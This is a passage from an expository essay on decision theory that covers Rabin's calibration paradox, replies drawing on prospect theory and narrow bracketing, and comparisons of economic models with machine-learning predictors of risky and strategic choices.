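Dawes's results are also the best argument for crude rules. Equal weights beat the human judges in all three rows, although the admissions committee's figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students. His most famous model predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they fight from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they made love, and 28 of the 30 happy ones did the opposite. In *The surprising power of simple predictions*, Harford (2026) advises asking couples how happy they are before they start counting, since the totals might change their answers; one woman decided to divorce after seeing hers.

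Such models work because the exact weights often matter little. If two measurements X and Y are equally variable and uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. Dawes tried random weights with the correct signs, and on average they predicted about as well as models built to imitate the judges.

Choosing the measurements and knowing whether a higher value of each is better or worse matters much more, and Dawes thinks people are good at both. The formula adds up the information, which people do badly. It requires that a higher value on each measurement predict a better outcome, whatever the other values are. Rent and commuting time probably meet this condition for Nadia once their signs are reversed. Commuting time would not meet it for someone who enjoys a fifteen-minute walk home, because they would like a shorter commute less.

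Dawes's formulas also score each case separately, so they can't produce circular rankings as the agent's rule does. His evidence concerns predictions of measured outcomes, not preferences, and the new students came from the same programmes as the old ones. It supports using rough weights for similar cases but gives little reason to trust them for very different ones.

Tversky defends even rules that can produce circular preferences. Comparing complicated options in full takes effort and can lead to mistakes, so a shortcut may come closer to a person's true preferences than an attempt to weigh everything. He says that anyone who uses a shortcut assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". This assumption is reasonable for a person choosing between two job offers, but less so for the car buyer, because the salesman decides which accessories to offer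 and in what order.

Nadia's agent is right to use a straight-line score if he applies it only to flats 20 to 40 minutes from her work and doesn't rank flats whose totals are within £2.50 of each other. The score must also include the features she cares about, and he must expect features that usually go together, such as a short commute and a noisy street, to keep doing so. Three answers are too few for him to estimate a curve, and a line he trusts only between 20 and 40 minutes is safer than a guessed curve.

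## Can a consistent model still extrapolate badly?

The agent's straight-line score was consistent but went wrong on a two-hour commute. A theorem in the economist Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) provides a more extreme example, in which a model satisfies every axiom of expected utility and fits a person's choices about small bets, but gives absurd advice about large ones.

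### From small bets to large ones

Suppose Ruth maximises expected utility, and u(w) is her utility when her total wealth is w dollars. She is risk-averse, so each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before. Someone offers her a coin toss in which she loses $100 or gains $110. She refuses, and she would also refuse at any other level of wealth. This means that, for every w,

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

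Let u′(w) be her marginal utility, the value to her of one more dollar when she has w. The left side adds up 110 dollars, each worth at least u′(w + 110). The right side adds up 100 dollars, each worth at most u′(w − 100). Therefore

110 u′(w + 110) ≤ 100 u′(w − 100).

The two levels of wealth are $210 apart, so every time Ruth becomes $210 richer, her marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of its earlier value.

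Now choose the unit of utility so that a dollar is worth 1 to her at present. The next $210 are worth at most 210 in total, the $210 after that at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even if the gains go on for ever, they are worth at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.

Losses work the other way. The first $210 she loses cost her at least 210, the next $210 at least 210 × 1.1, and so on. A loss of $1,680 is eight of these steps, and costs her at least

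210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 2,402.

This is more than all possible gains together, so Ruth must refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or gaining any amount at all.

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives a tighter figure of $1,000. We can reach it by comparing overlapping stretches of wealth. Let r be the value to Ruth of the last $100 she owns. Since she refuses the bet now, the next $110 are worth at most r. Since she would refuse again after gaining $110, the second $110 are worth at most as much as the last $100 of the first $110, which is at most 10/11 of r. Continuing in this way, all gains together are worth at most 11r. Going down, each $100 she loses costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $100 two steps above it. A loss of $1,000 therefore costs at least

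2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r.

Rabin lists many similar results, all for even chances:

| If a person always refuses to risk | she must also refuse to risk |
|---|---|
| $10 to gain $11 | $100 to gain any amount |
| $100 to gain $101 | $10,000 to gain any amount |
| $100 to gain $105 | $2,000 to gain any amount |
| $1,000 to gain $1,050 | $20,000 to gain any amount |

### What consistency contributes

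A financial adviser could easily build a model like this. Suppose he asks Ruth about bets of around $100 and settles on the utility function

u(w) = −e^(−0.00091w).

Under this function, she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever her wealth. Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy independence. But she also refuses any even chance of losing more than about $762, however much she could win, so the adviser would tell her to turn down an even chance of losing $800 or winning $1 billion.

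A cruder rule would do better here. The adviser could refuse any bet with a possible loss under $500 unless the gain is at least twice the loss, and accept any larger bet whose average result is positive. This rule accepts far too many large risks, but it matches Ruth's refusals and accepts the chance of a billion. It can do both because it treats small and large bets separately. In the expected-utility model, each refusal limits a different part of the same curve, so the limits add up.

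This connection also makes the mistake easier to find. The adviser can work out what the model implies about a loss of $1,000 and ask Ruth whether she agrees. If she doesn't, he knows that either her answers about small bets or the model has to change, although he can't tell which from the theorem.

Someone who wants to keep the model can decide to accept small favourable bets. A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over small changes in wealth, so an expected-utility maximiser should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. Rabin argues that this holds even for bets of $1,000 or more. Diminishing marginal utility therefore can't explain why people refuse to risk $100 on a favourable bet, though it may explain why they insure their houses.

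In experiments with prizes of $10 or $20, researchers had found that expected utility theory fits people's choices better than a rule of maximising average winnings. Rabin counts this better fit as evidence against the theory, because expected utility with a sensible attitude to large risks would predict almost the same choices as that rule.

Paul Samuelson had found a related result in 1963. A colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet over a wide enough range of wealth must refuse the hundred too. He would want to skip the last bet however the earlier ones had turned out, so a hundred bets are no better for him than ninety-nine. The same reasoning then rules out the ninety-ninth bet, and each one before it. Yet the hundred bets have an average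 gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. Samuelson suggested that people wrongly treat such small chances as zero. Rabin thinks the colleague was right to accept the hundred bets, and that expected-utility theory doesn't describe people's choices correctly.

Rabin's derivation assumes that Ruth's preferences satisfy the axioms, that the outcomes she cares about are levels of total wealth, that she refuses the bet at every level, and that she thinks the coin is fair. Critics have questioned each of these assumptions.

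### Gains and losses instead of wealth

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current position. They care more about losses than about equal gains, which is called loss aversion. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and people weigh outcomes by a distorted version of their probabilities.

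Loss aversion alone is enough to answer Rabin. Suppose Ruth values a gain of x dollars at x and a loss of x dollars at −2.25x. The small bet is then worth

½ × 110 − ½ × 2.25 × 100 = −57.5,

so she refuses it. She would risk $1,000 for any gain above $2,250, which is cautious but not absurd. She would also refuse the single bet that Samuelson's colleague refused, and accept a hundred of them together.

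The calculation uses only gains and losses, so its result doesn't depend on her wealth. Her refusals at different levels of wealth therefore all reflect the same attitude to losing $100. We can't infer anything from them about how she values a gain of $10,000.

This reply changes what counts as an outcome. The four axioms don't require outcomes to be amounts of wealth, and Ruth's preferences between lotteries over gains and losses satisfy all four if her reference point is fixed. Prospect theory's distorted probabilities violate independence, but she doesn't need them to avoid Rabin's conclusion. They don't seem to explain people's actual refusals either. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment that reference dependence caused the pattern, and that neither distorted probabilities nor the curvature of utility contributed.

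The drawback is that to predict a person's choice in a new situation, an analyst now has to predict their reference point, which determines what they will treat as a loss. Suppose someone gives Ruth $100 and then offers her the coin toss. If she still thinks of her position before the gift, she is choosing between a certain gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $210 or nothing. The coin toss is worth 105 to her, so she accepts. If she already thinks of the $100 as hers, she is risking a loss and refuses. Her choice differs even though her possible final wealth is the same in both cases.

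The problem also arises outside finance. Many health economists assume expected utility with a concave utility function, as Lipman and Attema (2019) note in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*. If a patient turns down a moderate gamble with her health, such a model can imply that she is absurdly cautious about a larger one.

In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, Charles-Cadogan (2026) tries to derive loss aversion and the reference point from the shape of utility. The theory keeps the stated probabilities but changes the outcomes and weakens the independence axiom, which applies only when mixing two lotteries with a third doesn't move the reference point or turn any gain into a loss. Another axiom makes the penalty on losses shrink as the range of possible outcomes widens. Charles-Cadogan proves that, under this theory, a person can refuse small bets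 and still accept a large one if the gain is big enough.

That proof depends mainly on the extra axiom, and Charles-Cadogan acknowledges that the shrinking penalty doesn't follow from concave utility. The theorem also starts with a person who refuses bets with equal gains and losses, which any strictly risk-averse expected-utility maximiser does without absurd consequences. Rabin's bets favour the person who refuses them, and a fixed penalty on losses, like Ruth's 2.25, is already enough to explain those refusals.

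### One bet at a time

If someone offered Samuelson's colleague one bet a day for a hundred days, he might refuse every one, although he would accept all hundred together. Loss aversion explains this only if he also judges each bet without considering the others, which economists call narrow bracketing.

*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) models a person who faces two risks, such as an uncertain salary and a bet. A narrow bracketer replaces each risk with its certainty equivalent and then considers the two amounts together. Her wealth from other sources never affects her view of the bet, so, as with loss aversion, her refusals don't imply an absurd one.

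If we describe outcomes as pairs, with a result from each risk, this person violates independence. Zhang keeps the axiom for cases where only one risk changes. If we describe each bet by its own result alone, the person needn't violate any axiom, but we have again changed what counts as an outcome. Experimental subjects seem to use one method or the other. According to Zhang, Andrew Ellis and David Freeman found that only about 5% of subjects were best described as partly narrow.

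Narrow bracketing can cost a person money. Suppose Ruth can make two bets on the same coin toss. In one she gains $110 on heads and loses $100 on tails, and in the other she gains $110 on tails and loses $100 on heads. She is certain to gain $10 if she takes both, but if she judges them separately, she refuses both and gets nothing.

### Giving up independence

Another reply is to keep total wealth as the outcome and drop independence. Suppose Ruth gives the worse result of a coin toss a weight of 60% and the better one 40%. Risking $100 to gain $110 is then worth −$60 + $44 = −$16, so she refuses. But she will risk $1,000 for any gain above $1,500.

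In *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2008), Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal show that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many other theories without independence. In *Calibration Results for Incomplete Preferences*, they describe the earlier result as covering almost all such theories that meet a smoothness condition. Smoothness matters because, as Machina showed, a person with smooth preferences behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser when lotteries differ only slightly.

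Ruth's 60% rule avoids the problem only while the rest of her wealth is certain. Suppose her other income this year may turn out above or below what she expects, by $1,200 on average, and that large surprises in either direction become exponentially rarer with their size. The chance that she ends up more than x dollars short is

½ e^(−x/1,200).

If she also takes the coin toss, then for any x of at least 100 this chance is multiplied by

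½ (e^(100/1,200) + e^(−110/1,200)) ≈ 0.9997.

The toss therefore makes every such shortfall slightly less likely. It also makes her less likely to end up below any other given level of wealth, so her overall prospects with the toss stochastically dominate those without it. Her 60% rule never ranks a dominated lottery higher, so she must accept the toss if she applies the rule to her total wealth.

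*Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) concludes that, for preferences in general, anyone who rejects small favourable bets while facing considerable other risks either violates stochastic dominance or doesn't fully combine the bets with those risks. Since most people have uncertain incomes, changing the outcomes is a more convincing reply than only dropping independence.

### Would anyone refuse at every level of wealth?

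People can also refuse for reasons that have little to do with utility. Commenters in *Rabin's Paradox*, an online discussion, suggest that a stranger offering such a favourable bet may be running a scam. They also point out that a student who needs $300 a month may be hurt more by losing $100 than helped by gaining $110. These reasons explain particular refusals, but they aren't evidence that the same person would refuse at every level of wealth.

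Rabin's argument still works with a weaker assumption. Suppose a risk-averse person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, and we know nothing about her choices above that level. If her wealth is $340,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Even if the assumption holds only over a narrow range of wealth, the conclusion is still unreasonable, though less extreme. Suppose Ruth refuses to risk $100 for $110 whenever her wealth is between $800 below and $4,400 above its present level. By the reasoning that gave the $1,000 figure, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 for $11,600. Many people's wealth moves across a range that wide within a few years, and it would be surprising if their attitude to a $100 bet changed with it.

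### Does she think the coin is fair?

*Calibrating the Subjective* (Whitmeyer, 2025) keeps expected utility and total wealth but questions the probabilities. If we don't know how likely Ruth thinks she is to win, her refusal may reflect pessimism rather than rapidly falling marginal utility. Suppose every dollar is worth the same to her, but she thinks she has a 47% chance of winning. Risking $100 to gain $110 then has an expected value of $51.70 − $53 = −$1.30, so she refuses. Risking $1,000 to gain $1,200 has an expected value of $564 − $530 = $34, so she accepts.

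Whitmeyer proves that a refusal then implies very little about other bets on the same event. If a risk-averse person refuses to risk b dollars to gain a, she must also refuse to risk B to gain A exactly when

B ≥ b and A/B ≤ a/b.

The other bet must risk at least as much, and its ratio of gain to loss must be no better. Ruth's refusal therefore rules out risking $1,000 to gain $1,100, but not risking $1,000 to gain $1,200. The theorem even allows the value of money to depend on how the coin lands, which makes it harder to work out her beliefs from her bets.

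It assumes, however, that she refuses the bet on one side of the coin. Pessimism can't explain her choices if she refuses to risk $100 for $110 whichever side she wins on. Let H(w) be her utility of having w dollars if the coin lands heads, multiplied by the probability she gives to heads, and let T(w) be the same for tails. Her two refusals mean that

H(w + 110) − H(w) ≤ T(w) − T(w − 100),

T(w + 110) − T(w) ≤ H(w) − H(w − 100).

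Adding these inequalities gives the original inequality with H + T in place of u. If Ruth refuses both bets at every level of wealth, Rabin's argument applies to H + T, so however large the gain, she must refuse to risk $1,000 for it on at least one side of the coin. An adviser can test Whitmeyer's explanation by letting Ruth choose which side to bet on. If she is only pessimistic about heads, she should be happy to bet on tails.

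### When choices are noisy

A model with consistent preferences can also predict badly if it allows for mistakes. People often choose differently when they face the same pair of bets twice, so economists commonly assume that the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage in expected utility. They then estimate a utility function and an amount of random noise for each person.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, give an example with two people, Anne and Bob. Both have utility functions of a popular form called constant relative risk aversion,

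u(x) = x^(1−a) / (1 − a),

where a higher a means more risk aversion. Anne has a = 0.8 and Bob has a = 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. They choose between $10 for certain and an even chance of $4 or $16, and then between the same options with every amount tripled.

| Options | Anne chooses the certain sum | Bob chooses the certain sum |
|---|---|---|
| $10, or an even chance of $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% |
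| $30, or an even chance of $12 or $48 | 69% | 74% |

Anne is more cautious with the smaller sums, but the model predicts that Bob will be more cautious with the larger ones. Tripling the amounts multiplies the difference in expected utility by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or about 2.16, for Bob. Because the noise stays the same, Bob's choices become more reliable much faster than Anne's.

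More flexible noise doesn't solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg prove that any two different utility functions of this form lead to such a reversal for some pair of options, even if each person has a different kind of noise and the amount of noise varies smoothly from one choice to another. The same holds for constant absolute risk aversion, the family that contains the adviser's exponential function. They cite an experiment by David Bruner in which more risk-averse people chose the riskier of two comparable options less often, contrary to the pattern these models imply.

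Unlike Rabin's theorem, this result doesn't depend on anyone refusing small favourable bets. Anne's and Bob's underlying preferences satisfy every axiom, and neither person is absurdly cautious. The problem comes from combining a convenient utility formula with noise, and an analyst with data only on small sums has no reason to suspect it. Sung and Wincelberg recommend other formulas, including mixtures of two functions from the same family, which can fit both people without making the more cautious one look bolder at higher stakes.

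## Do structured models predict better in new settings?

Ruth's financial adviser fitted a formula from economic theory to her choices about small bets and got absurd advice about large ones. That doesn't show he would have done better without a theory. Researchers have tested whether theory helps by comparing economic and psychological models with machine-learning algorithms, which look for patterns in data without assuming much about how people choose.

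A structured model takes its form from a theory, so only a few numbers have to be estimated from data. The adviser's utility function had one such number. A random forest, a popular flexible algorithm, is not based on a theory of choice. It builds many decision trees and averages their predictions. Each tree sorts lotteries by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the top prize is above $50, and predicts the average answer among the lotteries that end up in the same group.

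### Held-out data and new domains

A flexible algorithm can fit past choices by matching random variation in them. To guard against this, researchers hide part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and measure its errors on the hidden part. In tenfold cross-validation, they split the data into ten parts, hide each part in turn, and average the ten results.

Holding out some of the data tests a model on new cases of the same kind as the old ones. Suppose the letting agent knew how Nadia valued a hundred flats, all 20 to 40 minutes from her work, and set ten aside before fitting his straight-line rule. The rule would do well on all ten but still be badly wrong about the room two hours away. Holding out more flats from the same range wouldn't reveal the problem.

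Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes out-of-sample tests, in which the new data come from the same source as the original data, from out-of-domain tests, in which they come from a different source. The new domain might involve different options, people or circumstances. Economists often need out-of-domain predictions. For example, an insurer may want to know what people will pay for new plans when it has only seen them choose among the old ones.

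### Predicting one group from another

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested both kinds of prediction on the same data. They predicted people's certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes, using data on 44 groups of subjects from 14 earlier papers. Thirty of the groups came from a single paper that studied 30 countries. Each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

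They compared four methods:

1. Expected utility, with one adjustable number for risk aversion. They applied it to the prizes and not to total wealth.
2. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory, with four adjustable numbers.
3. A random forest.
4. Kernel regression, which predicts the value of a lottery from the answers to similar lotteries, giving the most similar ones the most weight.

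In their version of prospect theory, a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise has the value

w(p) v(z₁) + (1 − w(p)) v(z₂),

where v(z) is z^α for gains and −(−z)^β for losses, and

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ and γ are both 1, then w(p) = p and the formula gives expected utility. Other values distort the probabilities. For example, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 19%.

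When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the methods within the same group, using tenfold cross-validation, the flexible algorithms predicted slightly better than the economic models. Both algorithms had smaller errors than either economic model in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

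They then fitted each method to one group and used it, unchanged, to predict the answers of another. With 44 groups there are 1,892 ways to do this. The transfer error is the size of a typical miss in the second group (the square root of the average squared error). Some groups are harder to predict than others, because their members disagree more about what a lottery is worth. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues also calculated the normalized transfer error, which is

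transfer error ÷ lowest error of any method fitted directly to the second group.

If a model fitted to another group typically misses by $6, and the best method fitted to the group itself misses by $4, the normalized transfer error is 6/4, or 1.5.

| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

In the most favourable cases, both methods did almost as well as if they had learned from the second group directly. The random forest's failures were much worse, with an error at least 6.42 times the best achievable in one test out of twenty. It was sometimes far less accurate than prospect theory and rarely far more accurate.

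The range between the two percentiles covers 90% of the tests, but Andrews and colleagues can guarantee only 81% coverage for a group outside the data, and only if the groups are like random draws from a common source. That assumption is doubtful because 30 of the groups come from one paper, although treating each of the 14 papers as a single group gave similar results. The comparison also includes only two algorithms, mostly with their standard settings. Tuning them by cross-validation within the first group made them transfer worse. The gap between flexible and economic models narrowed when the models were trained on three groups instead of one.

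### New people or new lotteries?

Memorising the quirks of one group of people does not seem to be the main reason the random forest predicted poorly in new settings. If it were, the random forest should also do badly between groups that valued the same lotteries. The paper on 30 countries allows a check, because 29 of its groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of them. Among these groups, the ranges of transfer error for the different methods were indistinguishable. The normalized errors still differed somewhat, but by less than before.

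The random forest's worst failures therefore seem to come more from new lotteries than from new people. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, one group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility with u(x) = x^0.58 also fits the answer. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both predictions are a dollar too low.

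Suppose the second group instead values a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and answers $11. The utility function predicts $10.87. (The paper gives 10.8, using a risk-aversion figure that doesn't quite fit the $3.) The tree still predicts $3, although this lottery can't pay less than $10. A random forest has the same limitation because it averages past answers, so it can't predict a value above the highest of them.

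Andrews and colleagues then checked whether they could predict from the lotteries alone, without anyone's answers, how much worse the random forest would do than prospect theory. Predictions based on both sets of lotteries had a squared error 70% lower than the best constant guess. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied among the lotteries used for fitting. In three groups it didn't, because the experimenters had changed only the probabilities. When the random forest was fitted to one of those groups, its error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times otherwise.

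Liang mentions similar evidence from development policy. Gechter and colleagues found in 2019 that structural economic models recommended better conditional cash transfer policies in new places than flexible algorithms did. These policies pay families who meet conditions such as keeping their children in school. Liang adds that establishing how widely the result holds will take more studies.

### How much a model explains and how much it rules out

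Prospect theory predicted nearly as well as the random forest within each group, but that alone doesn't show whether the theory is right. Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors have proposed two measures that help, and Liang explains both.

The first is completeness. It compares a model's error with the error of a naive rule, such as valuing every lottery at its average payoff, and with the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same information:

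completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

Suppose the naive rule has a squared error of 100, the model has 70, and no rule could do better than 60. The model eliminates 30 of the 40 points of removable error, so its completeness is 75%. The lowest possible error is rarely zero, since two people can value the same lottery differently. If many people have answered each question, researchers can estimate this minimum by predicting the average answer to each question and measuring the error. Otherwise they approximate it with the error of a flexible algorithm.

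A low score means a better theory could predict better from the same information. If the score is high but the predictions are still poor, a new formula won't help much. The researcher needs new information, such as the person's age or how the experimenter described the lottery. Economic models are nearly complete for lotteries with two or three known outcomes, but far from complete when people value lotteries with unknown probabilities.

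But a model can also be nearly complete because it can fit almost any pattern of answers. The second measure, restrictiveness, tests for this. Researchers generate random patterns of answers, fit the model as closely as possible to each, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline.

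Selten's measure, which is the share of possible outcomes a theory allows, can miss important differences. Suppose two models predict what share of people will accept a bet with a small prize and what share will accept the same bet with a large prize. Model A predicts only that the share will be larger for the large prize. Model B divides all possible pairs of shares into a fine chessboard and allows those on the black squares. Each model allows half of the possible results, so Selten's measure rates them equally strict. But every result is close to a black square, so Model B's restrictiveness is almost 0. Model A's restrictiveness is 0.5 if the baseline predicts the same share for both bets, because Model A fits half of the random results exactly and does no better than the baseline on the rest.

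Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so its good fit there is weak evidence that people distort probabilities the way the theory describes. A good fit to lotteries with more possible prizes would be stronger evidence, because the theory is more restrictive for those.

This low score is also evidence that flexibility alone doesn't explain the random forest's failures. Prospect theory is also quite flexible on these lotteries, as Andrews and colleagues point out, but it transferred much better. One important difference is that prospect theory's four parameters, once fitted to the data, determine the value of every other lottery, including those with prizes that nobody in the first group had seen.

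### The dispute over choices13k

In the 2010s, flexible algorithms had a poor record at predicting choices between lotteries, partly because the data sets were small. One of the larger ones, CPC15, came from a 2015 prediction competition and recorded 446 participants' choices in 150 problems. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each option. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) reported an error of 7.39 for a neural network given only the prizes and probabilities, and 0.99 for a psychological model called BEAST. These figures are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so a score of 1 corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points.

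BEAST assumes that people compare the average payoffs of two lotteries and also imagine drawing outcomes from them, sometimes in biased ways. For example, they may imagine the worst outcome or treat all outcomes as equally likely. Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to generate answers to about 100,000 made-up problems, trained a network on those answers, and then adjusted the network using the real choices. The network's error on the competition problems was 0.53.

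They also collected a much larger data set, choices13k, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It contains 242,879 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. Starting from BEAST cut the network's error from 3.9 to 1.6 when it could learn from only 1% of the training problems, but made almost no difference when it could learn from all of them. Theory could therefore substitute for data, at least when the hidden problems came from the same source as the training problems.

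In 2021, Joshua Peterson, a co-author of the 2019 paper, and several colleagues trained a series of networks on choices13k, removing theoretical constraints one at a time. The least constrained network predicted best. It could represent people who violate independence or transitivity, and it let the value of one lottery depend on the other lottery on offer. One commentator suggested that researchers could now leave inventing theories to algorithms.

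*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether models fitted to one data set could predict the other. The errors below are for problems the models were not fitted to.

| Model | Fitted to | Error on CPC15 | Error on choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological features | CPC15 | 1.10 | 1.76 |
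| Network first trained on BEAST | CPC15 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Least constrained network | choices13k | 2.01 | 1.33 |

Every model did worse on the other data set. The least constrained network had learned from far more problems than CPC15 contains, yet its error on CPC15 was about twice that of BEAST. This comparison is a little unfair to the network, because Thomas and colleagues included kinds of problem that Peterson's team had left out. BEAST also did badly in the other direction, even though it is based on a theory.

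The problems in the two data sets were similar in form, so Thomas and colleagues looked for a difference in behaviour. They found that the online workers' choices were closer to an even split, especially when one lottery stochastically dominated the other. For example, one lottery might pay $12, $14 or $96 with chances of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the other $12, $90 or $96 with chances of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first dominates because it is at least as likely as the second to pay at least any given amount, and more likely for some amounts. In CPC15, the share choosing the dominant lottery was between 84% and 100% for nearly all such problems, while in choices13k it was between 62% and 97%.

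Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers' choices were noisier than the laboratory subjects'. To model this, they took the network fitted to CPC15 and assumed that 27.6% of the online workers guessed at random and the rest chose less reliably than the laboratory subjects. For the rest, they multiplied the logarithm of the predicted odds by 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% will choose an option, the multiplication lowers that share to about 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to about 76%.

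With this change, the error on choices13k fell from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on choices13k, but the error on CPC15 rose from 0.53 to 1.43. The improvement suggests that the new data were needed mainly to learn how noisy the workers were, and less to learn what they valued. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the online choices in advance, because Thomas and colleagues estimated the two noise figures from choices13k itself.

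The best model of these workers therefore includes a good deal of guessing. A forecaster should keep the guessing in the model, but an adviser who wants to know which lottery a client would stand by should not let random clicks influence the recommendation. The laboratory choices may not be more genuine, either. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory subjects often ignored instructions, and one in which online workers paid more attention.

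### Strategic games

In a two-player game, the value of a player's choice depends on what the other player does. In one simple theory, the level-1 model, a player assumes the other is equally likely to make any move, and picks the option with the highest average score. If the first row of a game gives 17 or 30 points, depending on the other player's move, and the second gives 34 or 15, the averages are 23.5 and 24.5, so a level-1 player picks the second row.

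This model had predicted choices in existing experiments very well. Liang describes how she and Fudenberg trained an algorithm in 2019 to find games where the model would fail. When people played those games, the model did predict poorly, and another model better explained the patterns in their choices. Games that researchers pick for experiments may share features that make a theory look more accurate than it is, just as the agent's usual flats did for his straight line.

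Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, used a much broader set of 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two possible moves, and 4,673 people made 93,460 choices. The study measured completeness against a neural network, so a model with 100% completeness predicts as well as the network.

| Model | Completeness |
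|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Same kind of model, with a network adjusting it to each game | 97% |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. The theory predicts badly here because real players often fail to work out the best reply or assume that others will. The second model allows for such mistakes. It makes the chance of choosing row A

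1 / (1 + e^(−η[EU(A) − EU(B)])),

where EU is the row's expected utility and a larger η means less noise. For someone who cares only about average points, the two rows in the example differ by one point. With η = 0.5, she picks the better row 62% of the time, and with η = 2, 88% of the time.

The second model uses the same η for every game. In the third, a neural network uses each game's payoffs to set the level of noise, how many steps ahead players reason, and how noisy they expect others to be. The prediction still comes from the theory, using these numbers. Most of the improvement came from accounting for differences in difficulty between games. Zhu and colleagues also built a simpler index of difficulty from features such as how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires.

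They then tested the index on 500 new games with new players. People took somewhat longer on games the index rated as difficult and were less sure of their answers, with correlations of 0.23 and 0.24. But the new games came from the same generator and the new players from the same website, so the experiment confirms that the index works for games of this type but doesn't show whether it would work for a salary negotiation, where people aren't given a table of payoffs.

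### Centaur

Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to cover many more situations with a single model, Centaur, published in 2025. They took a large language model and trained it further on descriptions of psychology experiments and the choices people made in them. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) report in *Not Even Wrong* that the training data contained more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices better than existing models built for the individual tasks.

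Much of this evidence comes from tests within the same domain, on new participants in experiments that Centaur was trained on. Binz and colleagues also reported good predictions when they changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some new domains. These tests are closer to what Andrews and colleagues did with new lotteries, but they are harder to interpret because the underlying language model was trained on a vast amount of text, which may include descriptions of similar experiments.

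Orr and colleagues are sceptical for this kind of reason. They think Centaur's training was so extensive that it is unclear how well the model handles the unexpected. In their scorecard, they grant that it copes, but add that this is hard to judge without evidence independent of its training. They note that the model has 70 billion adjustable numbers, or 7,000 for every choice in the data. (They calculate that the model holds 14 million times as much information as the data, but their own figures give about 22,400 times.) Having so many adjustable numbers per choice doesn't by itself prove that Centaur will generalise badly. Thomas and colleagues observe that very large networks sometimes predict new cases well, for reasons researchers don't yet fully understand.

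A stronger objection is that Centaur rules out very little. Orr and colleagues argue that it could learn to reproduce almost any regular pattern, including ones no human shows, such as remembering long lists better than short ones, which established theories of memory exclude. In Fudenberg's terms, Centaur may be nearly complete but hardly restrictive. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know why people choose as they do, even if the predictions are good, but it matters to a forecaster only if it leads to bad predictions in new tasks.

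### Prediction without the axioms

None of these comparisons shows that a model has to satisfy the axioms of rational choice to predict well. Prospect theory violates independence when it distorts probabilities, but it was more accurate than expected utility within the groups that Andrews and colleagues studied. BEAST beat every entry based on prospect theory in the 2015 competition. One part of BEAST is a tendency to reduce the chance of immediate regret by choosing the option more likely to give the higher prize, and this tendency can produce circular preferences.

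Suppose three lotteries each give one of three prizes with equal chances:

- R pays $2, $4 or $9.
- S pays $1, $6 or $8.
- T pays $3, $5 or $7.

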